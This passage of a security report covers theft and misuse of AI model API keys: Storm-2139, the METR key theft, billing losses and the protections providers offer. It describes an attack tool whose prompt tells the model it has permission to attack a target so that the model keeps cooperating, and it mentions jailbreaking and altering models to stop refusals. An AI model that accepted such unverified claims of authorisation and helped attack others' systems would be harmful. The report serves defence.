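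Members of the network then speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame others. This reaction shows that the seizure alarmed the people involved. Microsoft takes it as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but resellers were still using stolen keys in 2026.

The seizure also came after Microsoft had cancelled and replaced the stolen keys described in its complaint. The complaint says the keys were used from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024 and that the misuse would otherwise have continued. It also says the defendants would probably start again if they got new keys.

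In February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and elsewhere. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* now lists the network as FizzDogg in a timeline of operations the company has acted against. No final judgment in the lawsuit appears to be public, so it is unclear whether it is still open. The allegations against the four named people remain unproven.

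### Attack tools that run on other people's access

Storm-2139's users generated images with stolen keys. By 2026, criminals were also using stolen keys to run AI agents that attack other organisations, as in one of the ARTEX campaigns.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found a commercial tool for this kind of misuse on a restricted criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. An AI agent then searches the targets for weaknesses while the keys' owners pay for the model. The seller doesn't provide a model. Bitsight expects thieves to start selling keys specifically for use in scanners like this one.

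The seller claims that the tool has produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify the number, which comes from the seller's own dashboard, and a finding in a security scan can be anything from a way into the server to a slightly outdated program. The advertisement shows that somebody built an attack tool around stolen keys and thought it would sell, but not how many people bought it or whether they broke into anything.

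A stolen key keeps the buyer's name off the account, and if the provider bans the account, the buyer can enter another key. Pogorelec writes that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training, but a stolen key can't do that by itself, because the model is the same whoever pays for it and may still refuse to attack a stranger's server.

Attackers don't need a key if they can find a model server left open to the internet. Researchers have counted about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, which has no login by default. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, describes how somebody connected an automated attack tool to one of these servers on 12 June 2026. The tool identified the software on a target, looked for known flaws in it and tried to break in, and the model's output determined what the tool did at each stage.

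The tool sent its instructions to the model with every request, so Clark's team at Sysdig could see how it worked. They watched for about 15 hours over two days, during which the developer added new stages and rewrote old ones. The stage that ran most often searched captured files for passwords and other secrets.

All the targets were on private networks. Some were practice applications that the developer had apparently set up, and others were in an address range that a training service for security testers uses. The instructions included a claim that the model had permission to attack the target. Clark thinks this claim was meant to keep the model cooperative, but for practice targets it may also have been true. Clark accepts that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, though taking computing power from someone else's server would still be illegal.

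This case involved no stolen key, but the tool could probably have used one. It requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by name, which an Ollama server doesn't supply. Clark concludes that the developer had built the tool to work with different suppliers and had switched it to a free one.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that somebody else had tried a similar arrangement in March, connecting a desktop AI program to an exposed Ollama server and giving the model control of 150 tools, many of them for breaking into networks and cloud accounts. The toolset is open source and comes with a version of Linux made for security testers, so its presence alone does not prove criminal intent.

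Most people who take over a model server seem to have more ordinary aims. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy server where almost all the abuse simply used up the owner's resources. One visitor asked for an erotic novel, and another wanted help with a microprocessor's documentation. Somebody also tried to reach Anthropic's models through the server. This was only one decoy, and people who look for open servers may want different things from those who buy stolen keys.

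Investigators also rarely learn whose account paid for the model in a real attack. In May 2026, Sysdig recorded an AI agent that started from a single software flaw and reached an internal database in four steps. The model ran elsewhere, so Sysdig could see what the agent did but not the instructions it received. A provider could find the account in its records if it knew which requests to look for. Unless the accounts are identified, nobody can say what share of AI-driven attacks use stolen access.

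### Keys with special rights

Some customers have extra permissions, and whoever steals their keys may get those permissions too. In Azure OpenAI, only customers approved by Microsoft get full control over the content filters. Customers who handle confidential data can also apply to change the abuse monitoring. If Microsoft agrees and the customer turns the monitoring off, Microsoft stores none of the requests or answers.

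Someone who stole such a customer's key could face weaker filters, and investigators might have no text to read afterwards. The complaint does not allege that Storm-2139 had such a key.

Security professionals also have good reason to ask for looser rules, because a model that refuses to help strangers write attack code hinders people whose job is to test their employer's defences. Some providers therefore offer vetted professionals access with fewer refusals. The provider vets a person or a company, but anyone who steals their key can use the same access unless the provider also restricts where the key works, for example to the company's own network.

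Outside evaluators may hold the most sensitive keys. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorts its data and keys into four levels of sensitivity. Keys to public models are at the second-lowest level. The level above includes keys that give access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and the hidden reasoning some models produce before they answer. METR also treats models as sensitive if a government restricts access to them. It keeps all this material behind internal barriers so staff can use only what they need.

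Those barriers seem to have limited the damage in March 2026, when an attacker stole a METR key and used it for three weeks. The key came from the server of a researcher who had no sensitive access, and it worked only with public models.

In May, METR learned from a tip that attackers were targeting it again. They seemed to be after money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. Using AI agents, they searched METR's public servers for weaknesses, tried to log in with passwords stolen elsewhere and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR found no sign that they obtained any non-public data. However, a faulty public service had exposed unpublished test results, including some from sensitive models, and the attackers had probed that service without finding the fault.

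No theft of a key with special rights appears to have been made public. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since few organisations hold such keys and both they and the provider might prefer to keep a theft quiet. METR published its account of the March theft, which involved an ordinary key, about five months later. Still, the attempt in May suggests that criminals have started to consider which organisations have better access than they can buy.

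### Whether criminals need stolen keys

Much of what a stolen key offers is available elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone can download and run it on a rented server. No provider then checks the requests, keeps logs or bans the user.

Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found a sharp rise in mentions of such models, including the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek. Members of some forums rank models by how readily they comply with requests, and some people alter models to stop them from refusing.

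Criminals who don't want to run a model themselves can buy cheap access to one. Pogorelec reports that one reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for a GLM model, about 95% less than the official service's $1.12. Criminals can also open new accounts with false details, which hides their real names from the provider.

The Storm-2139 case fits this argument quite well. By the summer of 2024, open-weight image models had been available for about two years, and people could run them at home without a provider's filters. The network's users could probably have made similar images with these models, but they used Azure, perhaps because the pictures were better or the program was easier to use.

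However, forum posts are an imperfect guide to what criminals use. All discussion of AI on these forums grew by 45% over the period, so some of the increase in posts about open-weight models reflects a wider interest in AI. Jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, was still the most common topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three-quarters. People who were satisfied with models that never refuse would have little reason to discuss jailbreaking.

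Each route has its own drawbacks for the criminal:

| Route to a model | Who pays | Who can check the requests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model API key | The key's owner | The provider, which sees the owner's name | Stops working when the owner or provider revokes it |
| Exposed model server | The server's owner | The owner, who is often not watching | Offers only the models on that server |
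| New account with false details | The criminal, or the provider if it gives free credits | The provider, which sees a false name | Low limits and a risk of a quick ban |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The criminal | Nobody, in most cases | Hardware costs, and no access to the best commercial models |

For fraudulent emails or crude images, the alternatives are good enough, and a stolen key does little more than save some money. It's more useful to someone who runs attack agents for hours at a time, because such agents use a lot of tokens and a better model makes fewer mistakes. Criminals seem to agree. The scanner that Bitsight found takes keys from three commercial providers, the ARTEX operators collected such keys, and some programs for testing stolen Amazon credentials look specifically for Claude models.

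Even then, an ordinary stolen key mostly gives criminals a model they could have paid for under a false name. The counterargument is weakest for a key to an unreleased model, or to one without its usual safeguards, because no cheap account offers the same access and an open-weight model may not be as capable. Less is publicly known about these keys than about any others.

A company whose key is stolen still has to explain the requests to its provider and deal with the charges, even if the thief could have done the same thing with a free model.

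## Bills and late detection

Many owners learn from the bill that someone has stolen their key. When a thief took one of METR's keys in March 2026, METR got no bill because the model developer had given it free credits. METR estimates that the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks.

### How METR lost the key and missed the theft

METR reports that one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlled them through a web dashboard. The researcher deliberately put the dashboard on the public internet behind a Google login. An AI tool had written the code, and the login check failed open, like some of LiteLLM's. When it stopped working, it gave no warning and let anyone use the dashboard for several days.

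METR suspects that the attacker was searching public records of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After finding the dashboard, the attacker asked an agent for its model API key and got it. They also added their own login key to the server so they could return.

A month earlier, METR (2026) had described much stricter controls. Staff reached models through a private network and an internal proxy that checked every request, and most services accepted logins only from approved devices. These controls did not protect a key that a researcher had put on a personal server.

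METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed the theft:

- Its staff were used to heavy traffic and strange errors. Large evaluations consume a lot of tokens, and many of the errors METR sees when it tests unreleased models have nothing to do with high usage.
- Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the rate-limited requests, which a provider refuses because an account is sending too many.
- It was not paying for the tokens, so there was no budget to run out. At the time, it also had no way to set a spending limit on a key of this kind.

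Refused requests can be an early sign of theft. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a post on Google's developer forum, a victim reports more than a billion requests in about a month. Google refused 99% of them and does not charge for refused requests, but the remaining 1% cost $6,909. Someone watching the error count could have noticed the problem well before the bill grew to that amount.

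When METR realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's server. It cut off the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and told the model developer. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings, and METR found no sign that the attacker had taken anything besides the one key.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, not a direct loss to METR. The model developer bore the cost of running the models, which was probably lower than the price it charges customers.

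METR again depended on outsiders for warnings in May, when attackers apparently looking for frontier models targeted it. After a tip alerted it to the attackers, METR took nearly all its public services offline. A few days later, it put a service back online without noticing a fault that exposed unpublished test results. An independent researcher found the fault, and METR paid the researcher a bounty.

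METR has since hired a security lead and tightened its rules on putting its credentials on other people's machines. Researchers now need a security review before they publish an application, and public applications run separately from internal systems. METR has also shortened the life of its credentials and added spend alerts to keys where it can. It has begun monitoring for unusual key use and reduced false alarms.

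### A small firm's $82,314 bill

For a company that pays for its own usage, a much shorter theft can be worse. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a three-developer team in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. Over 48 hours in February 2026, somebody used the team's key to run up $82,314.44 in charges, mostly for Gemini 3 Pro's text and image models. The developers feared that paying even a third of this would bankrupt them.

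These figures come only from a Reddit post by one of the developers. The cause is also uncertain. The developers deny knowingly exposing the key, while Tom's Hardware notes that several Reddit users suspected Google's change that made Maps keys, which previously didn't have to be secret, work as Gemini keys.

Unit 42 has handled cases in which charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim discovered and contained the theft. It doesn't name the victims or providers or say how long the thefts lasted, so outsiders can't check the figure. Unit 42 investigated the cases itself, so its account is stronger evidence than a forum post, but it also sells protection against such thefts. Google's investigators also describe a loss of almost $1 million, but without names, readers can't tell whether both companies mean the same victim.

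eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that Google has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 a day. At that rate, a thief would need less than ten days to reach $1 million.

### A simple way to estimate the loss

Without a spending cap, the loss is the thief's spending rate multiplied by the time until the key stops working:

loss = spending rate × hours until revocation

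The spending rate is the number of tokens the thief uses per hour multiplied by the price per token. The thief in the METR case used about $1,190 worth of credits an hour on average, compared with $1,715 an hour in the Mexican case. METR's total was seven times as high because the theft lasted more than ten times as long.

The hours until revocation include the time to notice the theft, find the right key and disable it. Disabling the key may not take effect immediately. HackingPassion's *API-Security* reports that deleted Google keys kept working for about 23 minutes, which would have cost the Mexican firm another $657 at its average rate.

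A working spending cap limits the bill to the cap plus whatever the thief spends before the provider's meter catches up:

largest bill = cap + (spending rate × metering delay)

An owner can't know how many tokens a thief will use, so the rate of spending in a real theft is a more useful starting point than the published price per token. The table applies the Mexican firm's rate to a hypothetical cap of $500 a month, which would have left plenty of room for the firm's normal use.

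| Situation | Calculation | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, key works for 48 hours | $1,715 × 48 | About $82,300 |
| $500 cap, meter 10 minutes behind | $500 + ($1,715 × 1/6) | About $790 |
| $500 cap, meter 24 hours behind | $500 + ($1,715 × 24) | About $41,700 |

If the delay had been one day, the firm would still have owed half the original bill, and lowering the cap to zero would have saved it only another $500. For a small customer, how quickly the meter updates matters far more than the exact cap.

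Both delays in the table are realistic. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes for spending caps on Gemini projects. PPC Land dates these caps to 16 March 2026, a month after the theft in Mexico. On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, a log records each model call within minutes, but the cost reaches the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). InfoQ also describes a theft on AWS that cost $14,000. A thief using Claude models could spend that much before a limit based on billing data took effect.

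Average rates can also understate the danger, because thieves often spend in bursts. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) describes the case of Rod Danan, who runs a job interview preparation company. In March he received an alert that Google had charged him $3,000. Within five minutes, while he was looking for the cause, Google charged him another $5,000. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would let through $10,000, but the charges may have covered earlier usage, in which case the true rate was lower.

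### Alerts that nobody acted on

In *Unauthorized Gemini API charges on May 2, 2026 (MXN $40K+)* (2026), a developer in Mexico describes a theft that set off two alerts on the Saturday of a holiday weekend. At 4:51 a.m., Google warned that the project had reached 150% of its 300-peso budget. At 9:06, it reported a cost of 40,266 pesos (about $2,000), compared with an expected 316 pesos.

The developer noticed both alerts only after posting about the charges. The recorded cost had grown by about 9,400 pesos an hour between the two alerts, so disabling the key after the first would probably have prevented most of the loss. The exact saving is uncertain because some of the later charges may have been for requests the thief had already sent.

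In another case, the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop reports in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) that billing data took ten hours to appear during a theft that cost $14,000, so there was no data to act on in the meantime.

### Who has to pay

Google's rules leave most of the cost with the customer. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* warns that caps do not take effect instantly and that customers remain responsible for anything they spend in the meantime. Techzine reports that Google cited "shared responsibility" in its answer to the Mexican firm about the theft. Under that model, Google secures its own infrastructure and customers protect their keys.

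The victim of the $6,909 theft said Google's support staff told them that any usage not caused by a direct error on Google's side generally counts as "valid usage", even if the customer never intended it. This would include usage from nearly every stolen key, since the provider's systems are working correctly when they accept one.

Microsoft's customer agreement is less clear about whether a customer is responsible for a thief's usage. Unit 42 says that victims in general have "very little recourse" to recover the money, though it does not discuss particular contracts.

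Google also sets a monthly limit on each account, which customers may mistake for protection against a large bill. The limit starts at $250 for paying customers, according to Google's *Billing*. It rises automatically to $2,000 and then to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more as the account gets older and the customer pays more. An account can reach the top level after 30 days and $1,000 in payments, including payments for other Google Cloud products. A company that has paid only for Maps may therefore have a very high limit for Gemini. Johnson reports that one victim had expected a $250 limit to hold.

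The rules as written do not distinguish between payments for the owner's usage and payments for a thief's. If Google charges the owner's card during a theft, the payment could help the account qualify for a higher limit.

Customers who buy credits in advance risk less, because their keys stop working when the balance runs out. They can still lose the whole balance and any automatic top-ups, and Google does not normally refund prepaid credits.

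### Refunds

Some victims get their money back. Danan's bill reached $10,138, almost all of it for making videos and images with services he had never used. He had published his key in a web page, following Google's instructions for Maps. Google first refused him a refund, saying it had found no evidence of fraud. After The Register published Johnson's article, Google reimbursed Danan and another customer named in it, but kept its policy of raising limits automatically.

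Other victims report less success. In *Massive Overbilling by Gemini API ($9,337.48)*, a customer says Google denied a claim even though its own security team had flagged the account as hijacked. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* describes a dispute over an old Maps key, and the dispute was still unresolved after two months. The Mexican firm said Google had not offered to reduce its $82,314 bill, and no later outcome seems to be public.

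Apart from Google's two reimbursements, these accounts come only from the victims. They also can't show how often Google gives refunds, since a customer who gets one quickly has little reason to complain on a forum. The reimbursements do show that Google can make exceptions to its rules, and their timing suggests that press attention helped.

In June 2023, when criminals mostly wanted cloud servers for mining cryptocurrency, Google promised to reimburse victims of such attacks for up to $1 million in costs, as Weiss (2023) reported in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*. Under Google's rules for Gemini billing and spend caps, however, customers are responsible for overages.

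### Why heavy users are hardest to protect

An anomaly alert compares current spending with the customer's normal spending. IT Brief UK explains that Google's system builds this baseline from a project's past costs and looks for unusual daily changes. It works best for customers with small, steady bills. The Mexican firm's two-day bill was more than 450 times its normal monthly bill, so it would have exceeded almost any threshold.

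The thief in the METR incident used about $28,600 worth of credits a day. A laboratory might spend $10,000 on a quiet day and $150,000 on a day with large evaluations. On many days, a theft of that size would leave its total spending within the normal range. If the laboratory set its alert threshold low enough to catch the thief, each large evaluation would also trigger an alert, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

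A spending cap has the same weakness, because a heavy user has to set it above the largest legitimate bill. In a quiet month, a thief can spend a lot before reaching it. The cap then makes up most of the possible loss in the formula above, and a faster meter does little to reduce that loss.

Large companies can also overlook waste by their own staff. TNW's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* describes an internal Amazon project whose costs went unnoticed for five months. The project spent an average of about $12,000 a day, and a thief spending at the same rate might have been equally hard to spot.

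Thieves also sometimes take over the accounts of companies that have never used AI models and turn the models on. AWS warns that its anomaly detection needs ten days of usage data before it can cover a new service, and that detection can then take up to 24 hours. The system did not cover Claude models on Bedrock until August 2026 (AWS, 2026). At $100,000 a day, a thief could spend $1 million before the system had enough data to flag the usage as unusual. An alert on the account's total spending could still work during that time.

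Heavy users can make anomalies easier to spot by giving each project or researcher a separate key and monitoring each one. An extra $28,600 a day may go unnoticed in an organisation's total, but it would stand out on a key that one person normally uses for $50 worth of experiments.

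## What model providers can do

Separate keys make a theft easier to spot only if the provider reports spending for each one. OpenAI added per-key reporting to its usage and cost dashboards on 4 August 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Many other protections depend on the provider, which decides how long a key lasts, where it works and what happens when somebody publishes it.

No provider appears to have published how many thefts its measures have prevented, so the best available way to evaluate each measure is to ask what it would have done in a documented case.

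### Credentials that expire within hours

A permanent key works until somebody revokes it. Under workload identity federation, a program on a company's server has no permanent key. It proves its identity to the provider and receives a token that soon expires. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange:

1. The customer's administrator tells Anthropic which outside identity system to trust, such as Amazon's cloud or GitHub's build service, and which programs may use Claude.
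2. The identity system gives the program a signed statement of what it is.
3. The program sends this statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and the administrator's rules.
4. Anthropic returns an access token that lasts an hour by default. The administrator can choose a lifetime between one minute and one day.
5. The program repeats the exchange before the token expires.

Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* says workload identity federation is available to all customers and covers every part of the Claude API. OpenAI launched a similar system on 26 May 2026.

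This would prevent many leaks through public code, because developers would have no permanent key to paste into a file. It would also have limited the damage from the poisoned LiteLLM releases in March. A stolen token with the default lifetime would have stopped working within an hour, whereas some victims left their permanent keys usable for five months.

It offers less protection if the intruder stays on the server. METR's attacker had their own login to the researcher's machine, so they could have kept requesting new tokens until METR shut it down. But each token belongs to a named service account, which might have helped METR trace the usage to that machine sooner.

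The main drawback of workload identity federation is the setup. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* lists three things an administrator has to configure: the identity system, the rules for accepting the tokens it issues, and the account the program will use. Rules that are too loose can give the wrong programs access. A company that rents servers from a large cloud platform already has a suitable identity system, but a developer working on a laptop may not have one.

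Customers who switch to short-lived credentials can also leave the old permanent key in place by mistake. If Anthropic's software finds a permanent key, it uses that key instead of the new credentials and gives no warning, so a company might think it had stopped using permanent keys when its programs still relied on one. Unit 42 recommends short-lived credentials but gives no figure for how many thefts they prevent.

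An expiry date on an ordinary key is a simpler alternative. OpenAI introduced expiry dates on 10 September 2026, and administrators can set a maximum lifetime for new keys. The working credentials that Truffle Security found in public GitHub code were all nearly a year old or older, so a 90-day limit would have disabled them all. An expiry date would do little against thieves who test a key within minutes, and it breaks the customer's own program if nobody replaces the key in time. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* recommends replacing keys every 90 days but does not require it.

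### Keys that work only from approved addresses

An IP allowlist names the internet addresses from which a provider will accept a customer's requests. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* says that OpenAI rejects requests from any other address, even with a valid key. Customers have been able to set a separate list for each project since 19 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Anthropic introduced its own version as a beta on 5 November, and its *Claude Platform release notes* describe it as a way to limit the use of leaked keys.

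METR's staff normally reached models through an internal proxy. If the provider had accepted METR's key only from that proxy, the key would not have worked on the researcher's personal server, and the attacker would have found nothing worth stealing there. But if METR had also approved the server's address, the attacker could have sent requests through the server. METR doesn't name the provider, so it is unclear whether an allowlist was available for this key.

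Unit 42 recommends restricting keys to approved network addresses because this stops a reseller proxy from using a stolen key from its own machines. A thief can still send requests through the victim's gateway, for instance with LiteLLM's example master key, because those requests come from an approved address.

Customers need fixed IP addresses to use an allowlist, and they have to list all of them. OpenAI accepts up to 50 entries and Anthropic up to 1,000. OpenAI tells customers to include their disaster-recovery systems, which may run only in an emergency. If an administrator forgets one, the mistake may go unnoticed until the main system fails and OpenAI refuses the backup's requests. Anthropic offers a separate allowlist for companies on its Enterprise plan, and its *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* warns that a missing address range can lock users out.

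### Keys that reach only some models or projects

Providers can also limit which models a key can use. OpenAI lets administrators restrict which models are available, and since 26 May 2026 they have been able to manage these restrictions automatically. Almost all of Rod Danan's Google bill was for videos and images, so restricting the key to text models would have prevented most of it.

Anthropic's customers can divide their account into workspaces, each with its own spending cap and rate limits. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, a key can belong to a single workspace, but some keys can reach any workspace that their owner can. A single-workspace key limits the damage more if it is stolen. Dividing an account this way creates some administrative work, and a developer may have to ask permission before trying a new model.

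On 15 September, OpenAI began letting administrators block the creation of new keys. This can stop a thief who has taken over an ordinary developer's login from making a key that the owner doesn't know about. Existing keys keep working, and a thief with an administrator's login could presumably turn the block off.

### How hard caps work at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's customers can set a monthly spend limit for the whole organisation or for one project. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, the limit stops usage only if the customer also turns on a setting called "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI then refuses requests once recorded spending reaches the limit, until the next month begins or somebody raises it.

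OpenAI's spending caps have an uneven history. Willison (2024) welcomed project caps in May 2024 because, according to its settings page, OpenAI would reject requests above the limit. That would let a developer publish an experimental demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

Customers later complained on OpenAI's forum that the caps didn't work. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one customer reported that a project had spent $1,800 against a $1,000 cap. Another replied that OpenAI had removed hard limits about a year earlier, but the first customer said they had worked until five days before. In *Project limits not being respected*, a user guessed that OpenAI had disabled the limits because usage data arrived too late to enforce them accurately. OpenAI added the current hard limits on 22 July 2026.

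OpenAI warns that spending can still go slightly over the limit, but doesn't say by how much. In *LangSmith continues making OpenAI API calls after OpenAI billing threshold is reached*, Bitcot_Kaushal reports that requests from LangSmith, a testing and monitoring tool from LangChain's makers, continued past a hard limit that had stopped requests from another platform. The user doesn't give the size of the overrun, and nobody in the discussion established the cause.

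Anthropic caps monthly spending on standard accounts from the start. *Rate limits* lists maximums of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the standard Start, Build and Scale tiers. Customers can set a lower cap themselves. Customers with individually arranged limits have no monthly cap.

Anthropic also limits how many tokens a customer can use per minute, which restricts how fast a thief can spend. On the Start tier, a thief using Claude Opus 5.5 at the maximum rate could spend about $16 a minute at list prices and would reach the $500 cap in about half an hour. On the Scale tier, the same model could cost $80 a minute, and the thief would reach the $200,000 cap in about 42 hours. These estimates exclude repeated text, which is billed at a discount, and a thief could spend faster by using several models at once.

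If usage had been metered quickly, the Start cap would have prevented most of the Mexican firm's bill, but the Scale cap would not have reduced it. The thief in the METR case would have needed a week to reach $200,000.

### Whether caps should be on by default

Default spending caps are needed mainly because some customers never change their settings. A small firm may not know that a leaked key can run up hundreds of times its usual bill in a weekend. Some victims had told the provider how much they expected to spend. One developer set a budget of 300 pesos with Google and lost about 40,000. If Google had enforced that budget, or even a limit ten times higher, the theft would have cost far less.

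However, a cap can shut down a customer's live service. If the company with the customer-support workflow has an unusually busy month, it could reach the cap and stop answering customers. On Anthropic's standard tiers, access stays off until the first day of the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends hard limits but warns that they can block legitimate requests.

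A thief can cause the same outage. At the rate of the Mexican theft, a thief would use up a $500 cap in less than 18 minutes, and the firm's own programs would stop too. Project caps reduce this risk if the customer keeps the live service in a separate project, because the service then keeps running after a theft from an experimental one. A cap on the whole organisation can still stop every project.

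Providers differ on whether they cap accounts by default. Anthropic caps its standard accounts, while Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* says workspaces have no monthly cap unless the customer sets one. OpenAI gives each organisation an approved monthly usage limit, on top of any limit the customer sets. But OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* says the company automatically moves customers to higher usage tiers as they spend more. Google does the same. A limit that rises without the customer's agreement is a poor substitute for a cap, because it does more to protect the provider from unpaid bills than to keep the customer's bill down.

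Small accounts should probably have a default spending cap that customers can turn off. A provider could set the cap at several times the customer's usual bill, warn the customer well before they reach it, and ask before raising it. For the Mexican firm, a cap of ten times its normal spending would have been $1,800. A day without the model would hurt most small firms less than a bill that could bankrupt them. The case is weaker for hospitals and banks, where an outage may do more harm than the theft, and these customers usually have staff who can choose suitable limits.

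### Revoking a published key without asking

Under its secret-scanning partnership, GitHub forwards leaked keys to the companies that issued them. GitHub (2024) announced in August that Anthropic had joined and would revoke any keys GitHub forwarded. Anthropic revokes them automatically and emails the owner.

OpenAI applies a similar rule beyond GitHub. Its account security advice says the company immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store.

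Detection is far from complete, though. Demir and colleagues still found working OpenAI keys on popular websites. They also found dead keys, but either OpenAI or the owners could have revoked those, so the study can't show how many leaks automatic revocation stops.

Automatic revocation would not have helped METR, whose attacker got the key from an AI agent and had no reason to publish it. Nor would it help with keys that malware sends directly to a thief. For keys in public code, whether revocation helps depends on how fast it happens. Thieves can use an exposed key within minutes, and providers don't appear to publish how long revocation takes after a key goes online.

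Revoking a key also stops every legitimate program that uses it. Stripe, which processes online payments, immediately notifies the owner of an exposed key and asks them to replace it, but deactivates the key only in some cases. If the key stays active, the owner can replace it without interrupting sales, but a thief can use it in the meantime.

Automatic revocation seems better for model keys than only warning the owner, because many owners don't respond and someone will probably misuse a working key in public code. A provider could instead restrict an exposed key to the IP addresses that normally use it and give the owner a day to replace it. This would keep the live service running in many cases, but it would not work for a key that visitors' browsers use directly.

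Owners of older Google keys may have published them for use with Maps. Google blocked exposed keys only from using Gemini, so the owners' maps kept working.

### Slowing a sudden rise in use

Anthropic's "ramp limits" restrict how quickly a customer's use of a model can grow. The limit for each minute is the customer's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step. If the customer successfully uses that much, the limit rises by another step, until it reaches the customer's ordinary rate limit. The limit falls after a quieter period, but never below a starting amount.

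OpenAI also refuses some traffic that grows too quickly. Since 2 September 2026, it has used different error messages for these refusals and for temporary capacity shortages.

These limits slow a thief, but the allowance can rise every minute, so a thief who increases their use gradually can still reach the ordinary rate limit. A customer who has recently run a large job starts with a higher allowance, so the limits protect organisations like METR least. Honest customers may also have to start large jobs slowly or spread out their requests.

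A provider can check whether a rise in use coincides with other signs of theft, such as requests from a new country or for a model the customer has never used. It could then pause the key and ask the owner to confirm the activity, as banks do with unusual card payments. Unit 42 recommends alerts for large departures from normal use. An organisation such as METR knows when its evaluations run, so it can judge a rise in use better than its provider can.

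### Monitoring and promises not to keep prompts

Some customers use models only if the provider doesn't keep their prompts. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their documents. A provider can still notice a stolen key, because it can compare token counts, times, models and IP addresses without keeping any text.

The conflict is sharper when somebody misuses the key for attacks or forbidden images. Automatic filters can check a request as it arrives, but investigators may need the text later to tell the intruder's requests from the customer's. Anthropic requires customers to accept 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception. This rule preserves evidence, but customers who can't allow retention have to choose another model. Azure instead lets some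 such customers turn off abuse monitoring, which leaves less evidence after a theft.

Since 20 October, a company that runs a gateway or resells access can tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, and Anthropic can then restrict that customer instead of the whole company. This should help when somebody misuses a gateway's virtual key. But a thief who has the real provider key can leave out the customer's identity, so Anthropic could still restrict the whole company.

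### Notice, freezing and refunds

A customer who suspects that a key has been stolen needs to block it quickly but may not know which programs depend on it. According to Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console*, customers can either disable a key or delete it permanently. Disabling the key lets them stop the spending first and investigate afterwards.

If the thief has taken over the account itself, revoking one key is not enough. OpenAI tells customers to reset the password before turning on multi-factor authentication, because turning it on doesn't end existing sessions. Customers can also log out of every device, but some sessions may take up to 30 minutes to end.

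Providers decide whether to refund unauthorised usage. Anthropic compares a model API key to a credit card number and says the owner is charged for a thief's usage, and OpenAI warns that the owner may have to pay after an account takeover. In the United States, federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so the card company bears most of the loss and has a strong reason to detect fraud. Model customers had no comparable protection in the cases described above.

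If providers guaranteed refunds, some customers might use a model heavily and then falsely claim that somebody had stolen their key, and others might take less care of their keys. Providers could limit both problems by refunding only usage above a set amount, or by refunding only customers who had turned on a cap.

### Which providers offer each measure

The table shows which measures each provider offered as of December 2026. A blank cell means the measure is unconfirmed, not that the provider lacks it.

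| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) | Amazon Bedrock | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials in place of permanent keys | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes | | Permissions attached to a server | Login tokens |
| Limits by project, model or service | By project and model | By workspace | Newer keys work only with Gemini by default | | |
| Limits by internet address | Yes | Beta, since November 2026 | | | |
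| Hard spending caps | Optional, since July 2026 | On by default for standard tiers | Optional for projects, since March 2026 | | |
| Action on published keys | Disables keys it finds online or in apps | Revokes keys that GitHub reports | Blocks exposed keys from Gemini | | |
| Response to sudden growth | Refuses traffic that grows too fast | Ramp limits | Alerts on unusual costs | Alerts on unusual costs, including for Claude since August 2026 | |
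| Refunds after a theft | | | Customer normally pays; some exceptions | | |

### What providers gain and lose from stolen use

A provider earns money when a thief uses a customer's key and the customer pays the bill, so its financial incentive to prevent the theft is weak. Spending caps can also reduce its income by limiting what honest customers spend. At Google, for example, the Threat Intelligence Group reports that these thefts cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the company's billing rules leave most of the cost with the customer.

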